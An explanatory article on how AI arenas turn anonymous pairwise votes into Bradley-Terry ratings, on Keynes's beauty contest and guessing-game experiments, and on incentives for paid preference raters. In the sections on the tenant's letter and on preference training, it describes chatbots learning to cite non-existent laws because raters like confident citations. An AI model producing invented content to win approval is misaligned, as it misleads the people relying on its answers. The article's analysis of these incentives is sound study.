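# Beauty contest dynamics when AI systems are ranked by aggregated human votes

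## How human votes become a score for an AI model

An AI arena is a public website that ranks AI models by popular vote. A visitor types a request, two models answer it anonymously, and the visitor picks the answer they prefer. The site uses millions of these choices to calculate a score for each model, then publishes a ranking. Most of the models are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which have learned from very large amounts of text to write an answer to almost any request. The best-known site is Arena, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena.

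In the 1930s, John Maynard Keynes compared professional investment to a newspaper competition in which readers pick the prettiest faces from a page of photographs, and the prize goes to the reader whose picks come closest to the average choice. To win, a reader has to think about other people's taste. Economists now use "beauty contest" for any game that rewards a judge for choosing what the other judges choose. Whether ranking AI models by votes is such a game depends on who takes part and what each participant stands to gain.

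### One battle

Developers also test models on fixed lists of questions with known answers. These tests are cheap and easy to repeat, but *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the paper describing the site's method, lists several weaknesses. The questions can leak into the text that models learn from, they seldom resemble the loose, back-and-forth way people use a chatbot, and much of what people ask has no agreed right answer. The site therefore relies on visitors' judgments. It asks each visitor only which of two answers is better, because it is hard to get thousands of strangers to give marks out of ten by the same standard.

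Suppose a tenant opens the site and asks for a firm but polite letter to a landlord about a broken boiler. The tenant chose this task, not Arena. The site picks two models and shows their letters side by side, and the tenant votes for the better one. A tenant who can't decide yet can keep chatting, perhaps asking for something shorter, and vote later. Chiang and colleagues also describe two buttons for people who don't favor either answer, "tie" and "both are bad". Arena's *How It Works* explains that the names of the two models appear after the vote. This whole exchange counts as one battle, and nobody pays the tenant for it.

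Hiding the models' names matters because a voter who knew that one answer came from a famous company might vote for the company. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes from people who could not see the names count toward the ranking. In another mode, visitors choose the two models themselves, and Arena keeps those votes only for research. An answer can also reveal which model wrote it, so Chiang and colleagues used a keyword filter to remove conversations that mention a model or its maker. Developers also enter some unreleased models under codenames to see how much voters like them.

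Chiang and colleagues also tried a check for abusive voting. It compares one person's votes with earlier votes on the same pairs of models, and flags the person if the two patterns differ by more than chance would explain. In principle, it could flag a sincere voter with unusual taste as easily as a vandal.

### From votes to rating points

The tenant's vote now joins all the others in a statistical fit. The obvious summary, each model's share of battles won, would be misleading, because a model that mostly met weak opponents would look strong. Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model instead, a method from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. It gives every AI model one number. If model A has the number a and model B has the number b, then

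P(A beats B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b))

where exp is the exponential function. Equal numbers give each side a chance of one half. Only the difference between a and b affects the prediction, so adding the same amount to every model's number changes nothing, and whoever runs the fit can pin one model at an arbitrary value and measure the rest from there.

The fitting program searches for the set of numbers, one per model, under which the recorded votes are most probable. Suppose A beats B in 60 battles out of 100, and B beats C in 60 out of 100, so the odds are 3 to 2 in each pairing. Under the Bradley-Terry model these odds multiply, so A should beat C at odds of 9 to 4, or in about 69% of battles, even if voters have never compared the two. If voters do compare them and A wins only 62% of the battles, no three numbers can reproduce all the results exactly, and the fitted numbers are a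 compromise. One number per model also can't represent a cycle in which voters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

The site shows some pairs of models more often than others, mainly pairs of similar strength, where an extra vote is most informative. To keep the comparison fair, Chiang and colleagues gave each vote a weight that falls as its pair becomes more common, so the scores come out roughly as if every pair had been shown equally often. The fit can also include features of an answer besides which model wrote it. Arena uses this for style control, which keeps the comparison fair by adjusting for length and formatting.

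For the public table, a conversion turns the fitted numbers into rating points. It multiplies each number by about 174 (400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10) and adds a constant. The multiplier makes a gap of 400 points equal to odds of ten to one, the convention of Elo ratings in chess. Early versions of the site did use Elo's own method, and Chiang and colleagues switched because Bradley-Terry scores were better for statistical estimation. News reports often still call the result an Elo score. In rating points, with R for each model's rating, the formula reads

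P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A lead of 15 points gives odds of 10^(15/400), which is 1.09 to 1, so the leader should win about 52% of battles. A lead of 100 points gives odds of 1.78 to 1, so the leader should win about 64%.

### How close the top is

*AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly digest of Arena's results from the Chinese technology site IT之家, listed the ten highest-rated text models in the first week of September 2026, with ratings from 1,507 to 1,492. With a 15-point lead, the first model would still be expected to lose 48 of every 100 battles against the tenth.

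The gap has since widened a little. On the text board that Arena (2026) published on 22 November, the top ten models scored between 1,501 and 1,527, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon in the lead. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) of 30 November lists the same ratings with margins of error. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led in September with 1,507 points. By late November it had dropped only three points, to 1,504, but had fallen to sixth, behind five models that had not been in September's top ten.

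| Lead in rating points | Expected share of battles won | Where such a gap occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 51% | First over second, text board, late November 2026 |
| 15 | 52% | First over tenth, text board, early September 2026 |
| 26 | 54% | First over tenth, text board, late November 2026 |
| 77 | 61% | First over tenth, web-development board, late November 2026 |
| 222 | 78% | Gemini 4 Carbon over Granite 4.1 8B, a small, cheap model |
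| 400 | 91% | Ten-to-one odds, by definition |

It takes many votes to establish differences this small. If two models were compared only with each other, it would take a little over 2,000 battles to distinguish a true 52% win rate from an even split at two standard errors, compared with about 50 for a 100-point lead. The fit also uses battles with other models, which can reduce the uncertainty somewhat but does not remove it. Gemini 4 Carbon's score of 1,527 was based on 4,255 votes and had a margin of error of 10 points either way, while Claude Opus 4.6, with 84,109 votes, had a margin of 3.

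For this reason Arena prints a "rank spread" beside each rank, showing the best and worst ranks the model could hold given every model's margin of error. The best rank is one plus the number of other models whose entire interval lies above that model's interval. The worst is one plus the number of other models whose interval extends above the bottom of that model's interval. On the rounded November figures, three of the other nine models in the top ten had intervals that extended above the bottom of Gemini 4 Carbon's, so the leader could have been anywhere from first to fourth among those ten.

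Granite 4.1 8B, at the bottom of the table, stood 222 points below the leader, but by the formula it should still win more than a fifth of their battles. On a fair share of everyday requests, voters apparently either see little difference between a frontier model and a small one or prefer the small one's answer. On the web-development board, where models write code for web pages, the top ten spanned 77 points, perhaps because voters can spot a broken page more easily than a mediocre paragraph.

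### What the score estimates

A rating estimates how likely a visitor to the site is to prefer one model's answer to another's on the visitor's own request. The site takes whatever visitors and requests arrive. In the data that Chiang and colleagues described in January 2024, 77% of conversations were in English, 5% were in Chinese, and every other language had less than 2%. Different visitors with different requests could rank the same models differently. Rankings already vary in a similar way between leaderboards. In late November, Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first for web development and eighth for text, at slightly different settings.

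The rating leaves out qualities that voters can't judge or don't care about. In the tenant example, one of the two letters may cite a housing law that does not exist. A tenant who knows no housing law will not notice, and may even prefer that letter because it sounds authoritative, but the vote still counts. The tenant also votes before anyone knows whether the landlord fixed the boiler, so the rating does not measure usefulness over weeks or months. In the early data the average conversation lasted 1.3 turns, so most people voted after a single exchange. Safety affects the rating only to the extent that voters care about it. If one model declines a dangerous request and the other fulfils it, the rating reflects which response the voter liked.

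The votes still have some value. Chiang and colleagues found that the crowd's votes agreed well with those of expert raters, and people who ask about something they know can often tell a good answer from a bad one. But that finding dates from early 2024, when models were much weaker. As answers improve, casual readers may find the remaining errors harder to catch. Arena heads its text board with the question "Which model is the best at everyday chat?" IT之家 publishes the same numbers with a more careful note that they reflect users' subjective preferences and are not a test of absolute ability.

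### From a Berkeley project to a company

Chatbot Arena began collecting votes in April 2023. By January 2024 it had about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 people on more than 50 models, and was receiving one or two thousand a day. By 22 November 2026 the text board alone had 9,241,799 votes on 427 models. Published totals for the whole site differ, probably because they count different things. AI Engineer's *AI model evaluation and leaderboards* cites the company's own figures for June 2026, which are 82 million cumulative votes and more than 10 million monthly visitors, while *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports just over 10 million side-by-side evaluations.

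The researchers turned the project into a company called LMArena in 2025 and shortened its name to Arena in 2026. Anastasios Angelopoulos is chief executive, Wei-Lin Chiang is chief technology officer and Ion Stoica is chairman; all three worked on the 2024 paper. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the company raised a $100 million seed round in May 2025 and another $150 million in January 2026 at a valuation of $1.7 billion. In October 2026 it raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

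Voters use the site for free, so the revenue comes from elsewhere. In September 2025 Arena began to sell AI Evaluations, a service that gives customers detailed analyses of how its users judge their models. By June 2026, Constantin reported, the company was earning at a rate of $100 million a year, more than three times the rate of the previous December. The chief executive acknowledged that this income depends on how much customers use the service and does not recur automatically. Arena names its customers as enterprises, model labs and developers. Some of the companies that pay for its analyses, in other words, are the ones whose models it ranks. That arrangement is no evidence of bias in the scores, but it does show what voters' preferences are worth to developers. (Arena has also begun to measure factual accuracy, work on multi-step tasks and departures from human values, which are different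 things from popularity.)

### The same judgments as training material

Arena shares some of its users' feedback with model developers. When it was still called LMArena, it told users that their preferences had already changed how developers train models and which ones they release.

AI companies also use human comparisons more directly in their internal work. A developer pays people, here called raters, to compare pairs of answers much as the tenant did. The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a rater will prefer. This usually involves the Bradley-Terry formula again, but the score now belongs to a single answer instead of a whole AI model. The reward model learns to take a request and an answer and output a number that is higher for answers raters tend to pick. It can then score millions of answers no human has seen, at little cost.

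Preference training comes next. The chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training program adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Some other methods train the chatbot directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. In either case, the taste of a fairly small group can have a wide influence. One public set of comparisons, released by Anthropic in 2022, contains 338,704 conversations from just 143 people, according to Chiang and colleagues.

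Fitting scores to an arena's votes doesn't change the chatbots' answers, but preference training does. If raters tend to prefer letters that cite a law, and seldom look the law up, the reward model will score confident citations highly and the chatbot will produce more of them, real or invented. If raters do look it up, the same training will push the chatbot toward getting the law right. The mathematics and the rise in the score are the same in both cases, so a higher score alone doesn't show whether the answers are better or only better liked.

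## The beauty contest and experiments on levels of reasoning

### Keynes's newspaper contest

In *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), Keynes used a newspaper beauty contest to explain why professional investors do not correct the mistakes of ignorant ones. Entrants choose six faces out of a hundred, and the winner is whoever comes closest to the average choice, so nobody gains by listing personal favorites.

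Keynes distinguished several degrees of anticipation. At the first degree, entrants pick the faces they themselves find prettiest. At the second, they pick the faces that most people find prettiest. But the other entrants are guessing too, so entrants at the third degree try to work out "what average opinion expects the average opinion to be". Keynes believed that some people practise the fourth, fifth and higher degrees.

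These degrees can lead to different choices. For example, an entrant reasoning at the first degree might pick photograph 12, which the entrant likes best. At the second degree, the same entrant would pick photograph 40, which the entrant believes most readers like. At the third, the choice would be photograph 7, which shows a well-known actress whom the entrant suspects most readers expect to win. If enough entrants reason this way, photograph 7 wins even though hardly anyone likes it best.

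Keynes thought professional investors in the stock market were in the same position, because they could sell at any time. In his example, an investor can buy a share for 25 and believes its future earnings justify a price of 30. Buying now makes no sense if the investor also believes the market will price the share at 20 in three months. Keynes called forecasting market psychology "speculation" and forecasting an asset's earnings over its whole life "enterprise".

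Keynes wrote that some investors still buy on their best long-term estimates, and that it makes a vast difference to a market whether they predominate over speculators. But they work at a disadvantage. Nobody knows much about what a copper mine will earn in ten years, and an investor who plans to ignore price swings can't safely rely on borrowed money. If a committee oversees the fund, a long-term investor looks rash to it and is judged harshly after a bad year. So guessing other people's opinions pays best where the true value is hard to know and takes a long time to become clear.

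### A test with cute animals

Planet Money, an economics program on the American radio network NPR, tried the idea on its audience. According to NPR's *Ranking Cute Animals* (2011), about 12,000 people watched videos of a kitten, a slow loris and a baby polar bear. NPR's *Our Cute Animal Experiment, Explained* (2011) says the program randomly assigned participants one of two questions. One group picked the animal they found cutest, and the other picked the animal they thought other participants were most likely to vote cutest.

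The economics blog post *Kittens are Cute* (2011) reports that 50% of the first group chose the kitten, 27% the loris and 23% the bear. In the second group, 76% chose the kitten, 15% the loris and 10% the bear. One listener in that group, Marla Wood from Colorado, liked the loris best but chose the kitten because she expected everybody else to.

The animals finished in the same order on both questions, but the kitten's lead was much larger among the guessers. Its odds against the loris were 1.9 to 1 when people voted by their own taste and 5.1 to 1 when they guessed. On the rating scale that arenas use, those odds correspond to leads of about 107 and 284 points. A ranking built from guesses would have had the right winner but greatly exaggerated how much people preferred it.

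*Kittens are Cute* objects that this is not the problem Keynes had in mind. Speculators who behaved like the second group would push prices toward the right answer more decisively than people who judged for themselves. The post seems right to attribute this to the choice of animals, since everyone knows that kittens are popular, whereas Keynes was writing about assets whose value nobody knows. The second group also had an easier task than Keynes's entrants, because they only had to predict how other people would vote, which is the second degree. NPR pointed out that a market full of people like Wood could produce a "kitten bubble" even if no one found kittens cute. That is possible in theory, but half the voters in this experiment did find them cute.

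### The guessing game

The animal test can't show how many steps ahead a person thought, because someone who thought one step ahead and someone who thought three would both choose the kitten. Experimenters avoid this problem by using the guessing game, which began as a tie-breaker in a French magazine. Every player names a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever is closest to p times the average of all the numbers, where p is a fraction that everyone knows in advance. Economists often call this game a beauty contest too, although it doesn't involve anyone's tastes.

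Take p = 2/3. A player who gives no thought to the others might name any number, and a crowd of such players averages 50. These are level-0 players. A level-1 player assumes that everyone else is at level 0, expects an average of 50, and so names two-thirds of 50, which is 33.3. A level-2 player assumes that everyone else is at level 1 and names two-thirds of 33.3, which is 22.2. In general,

level-k guess = 50 × (2/3)^k

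so level 3 gives 14.8, level 4 gives 9.9, and the guesses keep shrinking toward 0.

Zero is also the only equilibrium, meaning the only set of choices from which no player could gain by changing alone. If everyone names 30, for example, the target is about 20, and a player who drops to 25 wins outright. If everyone names any other positive number, a player can likewise win by going a little lower. Game theorists also reach zero by ruling out numbers step by step. The average can't exceed 100, so the target can't exceed 66.7, and no sensible player names a higher number. If all the players know this about each other, the target can't exceed 44.4, then 29.6, and so on toward zero.

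That argument holds only if every player is rational, believes the others are rational, and believes that the others believe the same of each other. A player who names 0 when everyone else guesses around 33 will lose. To win, a player should reason exactly one step further than the others.

### What players choose

*Unraveling in Guessing Games* (Nagel, 1995) reports the experiment that made the game famous. Groups of 15 to 18 people sat far apart in a classroom and played four rounds, and the winner of each round got 20 German marks (about $13). After every round, Nagel wrote all the numbers, their average and the target on the blackboard. Three groups played with p = 1/2, four with p = 2/3 and three with p = 4/3. With p = 4/3, the target lies above the average and guesses tend to climb.

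With p = 2/3, the first-round average was 36.7, so the best guess was about 25. Nobody guessed 0 in the first round of any group with p below 1. Almost half of the guesses in those groups were close to the level-1 or level-2 number, and few fell in between. Only 6 to 10% were at level 3 or beyond. The guesses changed with p in the direction the theory predicts, averaging 27 with p = 1/2 and 60 with p = 4/3. Evidently, many players were responding to the rules and not just picking a number they liked.

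Nagel's choice of p = 2/3 also helped her find out whether people start reasoning from 100 or from 50. With p = 1/2, both starting points lead through the same numbers, since halving 100 gives 50 and then 25. With p = 2/3, steps down from 100 lead to 67, 44 and 30, while steps down from 50 lead to 33 and 22. The participants' guesses fitted a start at 50.

Guesses fell quickly over the four rounds. In the four groups with p = 2/3, the median began between 28 and 35 and ended between 3 and 10. Nagel found little sign that players had learned to think more deeply, since the most common guess in every round stayed about two steps of reasoning below the previous round's average. Nagel preferred a simpler account, in which a player who guessed too high relative to the last average aims lower next time, and one who guessed too low aims higher. About 73% of the adjustments went in the direction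 this rule predicts.

### Newspaper readers, Danes and chess players

Students given a few minutes and a small prize might not try very hard. In *One, Two, (Three), Infinity*, Nagel, Bosch-Domènech and colleagues (1999) compared contests in three publications whose readers had a week or two to think. The *Financial Times* in Britain offered two business-class flights to New York or Chicago, the Spanish business daily *Expansión* about $800, and the German science magazine *Spektrum der Wissenschaft* about $600. In all three contests, p was 2/3 and the guesses bunched at 33, 22 and the equilibrium of 0 or 1.

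About 13% of newspaper readers chose the equilibrium, compared with nobody in the earliest student sessions and between 20 and 40% of game theorists. Choosing it was a mistake, since the winning numbers were between 13 and 17. Nagel and colleagues read 50 comments from *Spektrum* readers who had followed the reasoning all the way to zero. Of these readers, 21 chose a number between 0 and 1. The other 29 went higher because they doubted that everyone else would follow the same reasoning, but most still guessed too low, choosing numbers below 10.

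Some readers ran the contest on friends, relatives or school classes before sending in a number. Half of the 21 *Spektrum* entrants who reported doing this submitted numbers between 12 and 17, compared with 14% of all entrants. When the prize depends on other people's choices, sampling a few of those choices apparently helps more than reasoning further.

The largest contest took place in Denmark, where 19,196 people sent a number to the website of the newspaper *Politiken*. The average was 32.4 and the target was 21.6, according to Øvlisen (2009), in *Essays in Bounded Rationality and Strategic Interaction*. Guesses again bunched at 33 and 22, with another peak at 67, which can win only if practically everyone names 100. Only about 2% chose zero.

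Bühren and Frank (2009), in *6000 chess players took part in our beauty contest*, ran a contest through a chess news site. More than 6,000 chess players entered, and their average was almost the same as the Danish one, even though chess requires looking ahead. The 28 grandmasters among them averaged 33.0.

| Contest with p = 2/3 | Players | Average guess | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nagel's students, first round | 67 | 36.7 | 24.5 |
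| *Financial Times* | 1,476 | 18.9 | 12.6 |
| *Expansión* | 3,696 | 25.5 | 17.0 |
| *Spektrum der Wissenschaft* | 2,728 | 22.1 | 14.7 |
| *Politiken* | 19,196 | 32.4 | 21.6 |
| Chess players | over 6,000 | 32.2 | 21.5 |

The low *Financial Times* average may be partly due to the instructions, which explained the rules with an example in which 20 was the winning number.

A follow-up to the *Politiken* contest casts some doubt on what these guesses mean. About a year later, the Danish researchers invited the same people back and matched 1,520 of them one-to-one with a computer that picked a number at random. The winner was whoever came closer to two-thirds of the average of the two numbers. With only two numbers, the lower one always wins, because the target is below the midpoint between them. The best choice is therefore 0, and a player can work this out without predicting what anyone else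 will think. Fewer than 12% of the players chose 0. The others had guessed an average of 33.5 in the original contest, much like the whole crowd.

A guess of 33 is therefore weak evidence that someone has thought about the other players, since they may have only multiplied 50 by two-thirds. The few who solved the computer version had averaged 18.8 in the original contest, a little below the target, so they had slightly overestimated how far the other Danish players would reason.

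### The cognitive hierarchy model

Level-k models make the odd assumption that a level-2 player believes every other player is at level 1. *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2004) relaxes this assumption. Its players still believe that no one else thinks as hard as they do, but they allow for a mix of lower levels and judge the proportions correctly.

The model describes the whole population with one number, τ (tau), the average number of thinking steps. The share of people who take k steps follows a Poisson distribution:

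f(k) = e^(−τ) τ^k / k!

With τ = 1.5, about 22% of people take no steps, 33% take one, 25% take two and 19% take three or more. A two-step player assumes that all opponents belong to the first two groups, with 40% averaging 50 and 60% guessing 33.3. The player therefore expects an average of 40 and guesses 26.7, compared with 22.2 for the simple level-2 player. A three-step player, who also expects some two-step opponents, guesses 23.9. The average guess across all groups is about 33, close to the results for the Danes and the chess players.

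Camerer and colleagues fitted the model to 24 sets of beauty-contest data and found a median τ of 1.61. Values between 1 and 2 explained the results of nearly a hundred games of several kinds, and Camerer and colleagues suggest 1.5 as a general-purpose figure. They also point out that Keynes's wording implies few people go beyond the third degree, and the estimates support this. The model does not fit the two-person guessing game well, because it predicts that everyone who takes even one step will name 0, and far fewer do in experiments.

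### When the aim is to match the others

In these number games the target differs from the average, which lets an experimenter see how deeply players reason. In Keynes's own contest the entrant wants to match the average, so p = 1, and as Nagel notes, an experimenter then can't tell one level from another. If level-0 players average 50, the level-1 player names 1 × 50 = 50, and so does every player at a higher level.

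Looking for an equilibrium doesn't help either, because there are now infinitely many. If everyone names 73, the average is 73 and nobody can do better by changing their number. The same is true for 12 or 100.

A contest of taste works the same way. Suppose level-0 players pick whichever animal they find cutest, and half of them pick the kitten. A level-1 player who knows this picks the kitten, and so do players at every higher level. The result depends on the players' shared belief about what level-0 players pick. If they all believe that the others favor the loris, the loris wins, however few people like it. Players who start from different beliefs about the others' favorite will pick different animals, no matter how deeply they reason.

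In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling called the options that people converge on focal points. He asked students where and when they would meet a stranger in New York if the two could not communicate beforehand. The most common answer was noon at the information booth of Grand Central Terminal. A library or a bar would have served equally well, but the station stood out as a meeting place, and each person could expect others to notice that. In another puzzle, two people separately wrote down how much of $100 they wanted, and each got that amount only if the two claims totaled no more than $100. Of 40 people, 36 claimed $50.

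In a matching game, the winning option is the salient one, which people expect each other to notice. An option can be salient because of its quality, fame, position on the page or plain habit, and the players don't need to care which. Popular taste also makes an option salient, which is why guessing worked so well for the kitten. But the most salient option can differ from the most popular one when tastes are scattered or unknown and one option is conspicuous for some other reason, like the photograph of the actress.

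*The beauty of the contest*, an experiment on physical attractiveness, compares what people like with what they think others like. Participants first vote for the three women they like best, then for the three they believe got the most votes in the first round. The second task needs little calculation, but it depends on whether people share an idea of attractiveness and know that they share it. Voters in an AI ranking face the same task of matching others if they are paid for agreeing with them, but not if they are only choosing the better of two AI-written letters.

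### How matching shifts weight to public information

Most real judgments mix the two motives. An investor, for example, cares both what a company is worth and what others will pay for it. In *Social Value of Public Information* (2002), Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin model this mixture and show how strongly the wish to match others distorts the use of evidence.

In the model, a large number of players each choose an action, which is simply a number. Each one sets

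a = (1 − r) E[quality] + r E[average action]

where E means the player's best estimate and r, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the wish to match. At r = 0 the player just reports an honest estimate of quality. As r approaches 1, matching the crowd becomes almost all that counts.

Every player sees the same public signal about quality, such as an official forecast or a published ranking, and also has a private signal that nobody else sees. Both contain random error. A signal's precision is one divided by the variance of its error, so a precise signal is usually close to the truth. Let α be the precision of the public signal and β the precision of each private signal.

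A player who only wants to be right weights the signals by their precision, giving the public one α/(α + β). A player who also wants to match has a further reason to lean on it. It helps to predict quality, and it also helps to predict the other players, because they have all seen it too. The private signal says something about quality but nothing about what the others happen to have seen. And since everyone leans toward the public signal for this reason, each player has still more cause to do so. The process settles where the weight on the public signal is

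α / (α + β(1 − r))

If the public and private signals are equally accurate (α = β = 1) and people have no wish to match each other (r = 0), the public signal gets a weight of 1/(1 + 1) = 0.50. With r = 0.8, its weight rises to 1/(1 + 0.2) = 0.83 and the private signal's weight falls from a half to a sixth, even though the public signal is no more accurate than before.

The extra weight matters when the public signal is wrong. Private errors go in all directions and cancel out across a large crowd, but everyone shares the public error. If the public signal rates something 6 points too high, the average action will be 3 points too high when r = 0 and 5 points too high when r = 0.8. The crowd also agrees more in the second case, so an outsider who takes agreement as a sign of accuracy will be more confident even though the average is less accurate.

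Morris and Shin concluded from this that making public information more accurate can leave society worse off, because people respond by neglecting what they know privately. They judged welfare by how close people's actions come to the true quality, assuming that one player's gain from matching is another's loss. Many readers took the result as an argument against openness by central banks.

Lars Svensson replied in the same journal in 2006 that the model, with reasonable numbers, supports openness. A small improvement in the public signal does harm only if r is above one half and α is less than (2r − 1)(1 − r) times β. Because that multiplier is never larger than one-eighth, the public signal would have to be less than an eighth as precise as each person's private information, which Svensson thought very unlikely for a central bank's forecasts.

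The worked example supports Svensson. With r = 0.8 and equal precision, the average squared distance between a player's action and the true quality is 0.72. It would be 0.50 if nobody cared about matching, so the wish to match makes actions substantially less accurate. But it would be 1.00 if there were no public signal. People who rely too heavily on a decent public signal still end up closer to the truth than people who have none. Svensson's reply doesn't refute the overweighting, and it gives little reassurance where the public signal is poor and individuals know a good deal.

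### Language models as players

In *Strategizing with AI* (2025), Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues reran a series of the classic guessing-game experiments with language models in place of people and told the models what kind of opponents they faced. Most of the models, with the exception of Meta's Llama, chose lower numbers than human players had, and went lower still against opponents described as more sophisticated. Like most of the Danes, though, the models failed to find the winning choice of 0 in the two-player version. The study tested models from early 2025, and their successors are far stronger at mathematics.

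Choosing a lower number doesn't necessarily make a model a better player, because the target depends on who else is playing. The game also appears in many textbooks and articles, so a model may recognize it and recall the standard answer of zero, whereas a newspaper reader had to work it out. The adjustment to different opponents is better evidence of reasoning about others, because a model that had only memorized the answer would choose zero against any opponent.

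Barak and Costa-Gomes, in *Humans Expect Rationality and Cooperation from LLM Opponents in Strategic Games* (2025), had the same people play for money against other people and against language models. Participants chose lower numbers against the models, mainly because more of them chose 0, and the shift came mostly from players who were good at strategic reasoning. Some who chose 0 said they trusted a model to work out the equilibrium. Others, to the researchers' surprise, expected it to cooperate.

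## Whether voters and paid raters guess what others will like

Judges are in a beauty contest only if they are rewarded for agreeing with the other judges. They can contribute to a ranking, or mostly make the same choice, without being in one. In Planet Money's animal test, both groups put the kitten first, but only one group had to think about other people's taste.

People who vote on an arena choose the answer they prefer rather than the one they expect others to like, so the vote is a poll of taste, at Keynes's first degree. The tenant with the broken boiler wrote the request, needs the letter, and gains nothing by siding with a majority. There is usually no majority to side with, since nobody else has seen those two letters. The tenant also can't look up which model is popular and vote for it, because the site hides the names until after the vote. Other people may still be guessing what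 these voters will like.

This argument is based on incentives, but a few voters may still guess at others' preferences out of habit. Someone who can't judge which of two legal letters is better might pick the one they think most people would prefer. The site's check for abusive voting also gives voters a slight reason to conform, since it could flag people with unusual taste. But it would only influence voters who know about the check and care whether their votes count.

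Other people around the ranking have stronger reasons to guess.

| Participant | What pays | Degree of anticipation |
|---|---|---|
| Voter | A good answer to the voter's own request | First: own taste |
| Insincere voter | A higher rank for a favored model | Outside Keynes's count, since the aim is to move the average and not to match it |
| Paid rater whose pay depends on agreement | Matching other raters or a reference answer | Second, or third if the other raters are guessing too |
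| Developer | Answers that voters and raters prefer | Second: average taste |
| Buyer | A model that does the buyer's work well | First, or second if the buyer's own customers have to like it |
| Bettor | Naming the model that will lead the ranking | Second, or third if the bettor plans to sell the bet before it settles |

A rater who earns a flat wage and whose work isn't checked has as little reason as a voter to guess what others will like. Raters' incentive to guess depends on how companies choose them and what they pay them for.

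### How companies choose and check raters

The best-documented case is InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI built it with about 40 contractors, hired through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. These raters mostly judged answers to other people's requests, so they had to guess what the person who wrote each request wanted, not how the other raters would vote. For borderline cases, OpenAI instructed raters to choose the answer they themselves would rather get from an assistant.

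Agreement mattered more at the hiring stage. Candidates ranked several answers to the same request and flagged sensitive texts, and the researchers compared these rankings and flags with their own. They also graded answers that the candidates wrote. The final choice was subjective, with a soft cutoff of 75% agreement on flags and rankings. During the test, as in a beauty contest, a candidate who liked one answer but suspected that OpenAI's researchers would like another had a good reason to pick the researchers' favorite, since agreement could help them get hired.

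The screening test doesn't seem to have produced an unusually like-minded team. The raters who passed agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons, while a second group from the same suppliers, who had not taken the test, agreed on 77.3%. Raters can therefore agree fairly often without being selected for it, so a high agreement rate is not in itself a sign that they are guessing what others will like. If every comparison split the raters 84 to 16, the agreement rate would be 72.6%. This suggests that perhaps one rater in six held the minority view on a typical comparison, and these are the raters whose answers would change if they were paid to agree.

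Companies publish little about how they check raters. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, write that the current system relies on an honor code or on cumbersome checks by experts. They propose mixing in "golden questions", comparisons with a known answer, and paying a bonus to raters who do well on them.

The known answer has to be close to certain. In one of their models, a rater either reads both answers carefully or flips a coin. If careful readers split 95 to 5 on a comparison, a careful rater gives the expected answer 95% of the time and a coin-flipper 50%, so the company can tell them apart with a few dozen such questions. If careful readers split 55 to 45, the rates are 55% and 50%, and the company would mostly be rewarding luck. Liu and colleagues find clear-cut comparisons by taking the ones a reward model is most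 confident about. On most of the six public datasets they examined, the most confident tenth of the model's predictions matched the human choice more than 90% of the time.

In a test with 90 paid raters on the research platform Prolific, golden questions separated accurate raters from inaccurate ones better than the usual attention check, an item that tells people which option to select. This is good evidence that the questions detect carelessness, but it doesn't show how raters would behave over months of work once they knew about the bonus.

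Adding more golden questions has a limited benefit because raters adjust their effort to the test. If a rater's effort were fixed, the role of luck in who gets the bonus would shrink exponentially as the number of questions, n, increased. But a rater who is sure to pass will put in less effort until passing is uncertain again. Liu and colleagues prove that under the best contract the variance of the pass-or-fail result then falls only in proportion to 1/√(n log n). Going from 25 questions to 100 cuts it by a factor of about 2.4.

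Golden questions create only a weak beauty contest, because where nearly everyone prefers the same answer, a rater who answers honestly and one who guesses what others will like make the same choice. But these questions work only if raters can't tell them from the others, so a rater with unusual taste may decide it is safest to choose the popular answer every time. When a reward model supplies the known answers, the bonus goes to people who agree with earlier raters.

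*Users as Annotators* (2025) adapts the idea to unpaid users. A chatbot service shows a user two answers, one from a model known to be stronger, and gives more weight to the judgments of users who tend to prefer the stronger model's answers. These users earn no bonus, so they can judge sincerely, but the judgments of anyone who sincerely prefers the weaker model's style get less weight.

### What happens when matching pays

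Suppose a company has no reference answers and pays each rater ten cents whenever their vote matches that of another rater chosen at random. One rater prefers answer A but expects 65% of the others to pick B. Over a thousand comparisons like this, the rater can expect to earn $35 by voting honestly and $65 by voting for B.

If every rater reasons this way, B wins unanimously. A 65–35 split corresponds to a lead of about 108 rating points, but a unanimous vote corresponds to no finite lead, and a reward model trained on such data would learn that answers like B always win. The minority who preferred A may have had a good reason, for example that B cites a housing law that doesn't exist, but their votes no longer reflect it. The raters' agreement with each other also rises from 54.5% to 100%, which a manager could easily mistake for an improvement in quality.

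Companies can still check a rater's report against those of other raters, and when there is no answer key, that may be the only check available. Economists have looked for ways to use other raters' reports that still reward honesty.

### Peer prediction

A person's own taste is evidence about other people's taste, so people who like A usually give a somewhat higher estimate of its popularity than people who like B. In the example, raters who prefer A expect 35% of the others to pick A. Suppose raters who prefer B expect only 20% to pick it. In *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) used this difference to build a payment scheme they called peer prediction.

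The organizer first turns each possible report into a forecast of another rater's choice. A report of A becomes a forecast of 35% for A and 65% for B, and a report of B becomes 20% for A and 80% for B. The organizer then looks at what one other rater chose and pays the rater who made the report based on the probability the forecast gave to that choice. A common formula is the logarithmic scoring rule, in which the score is the natural logarithm of that probability. The rule is "proper", meaning that people expect the highest score when the forecast matches what they believe. Adding $2 to each score keeps the payments positive.

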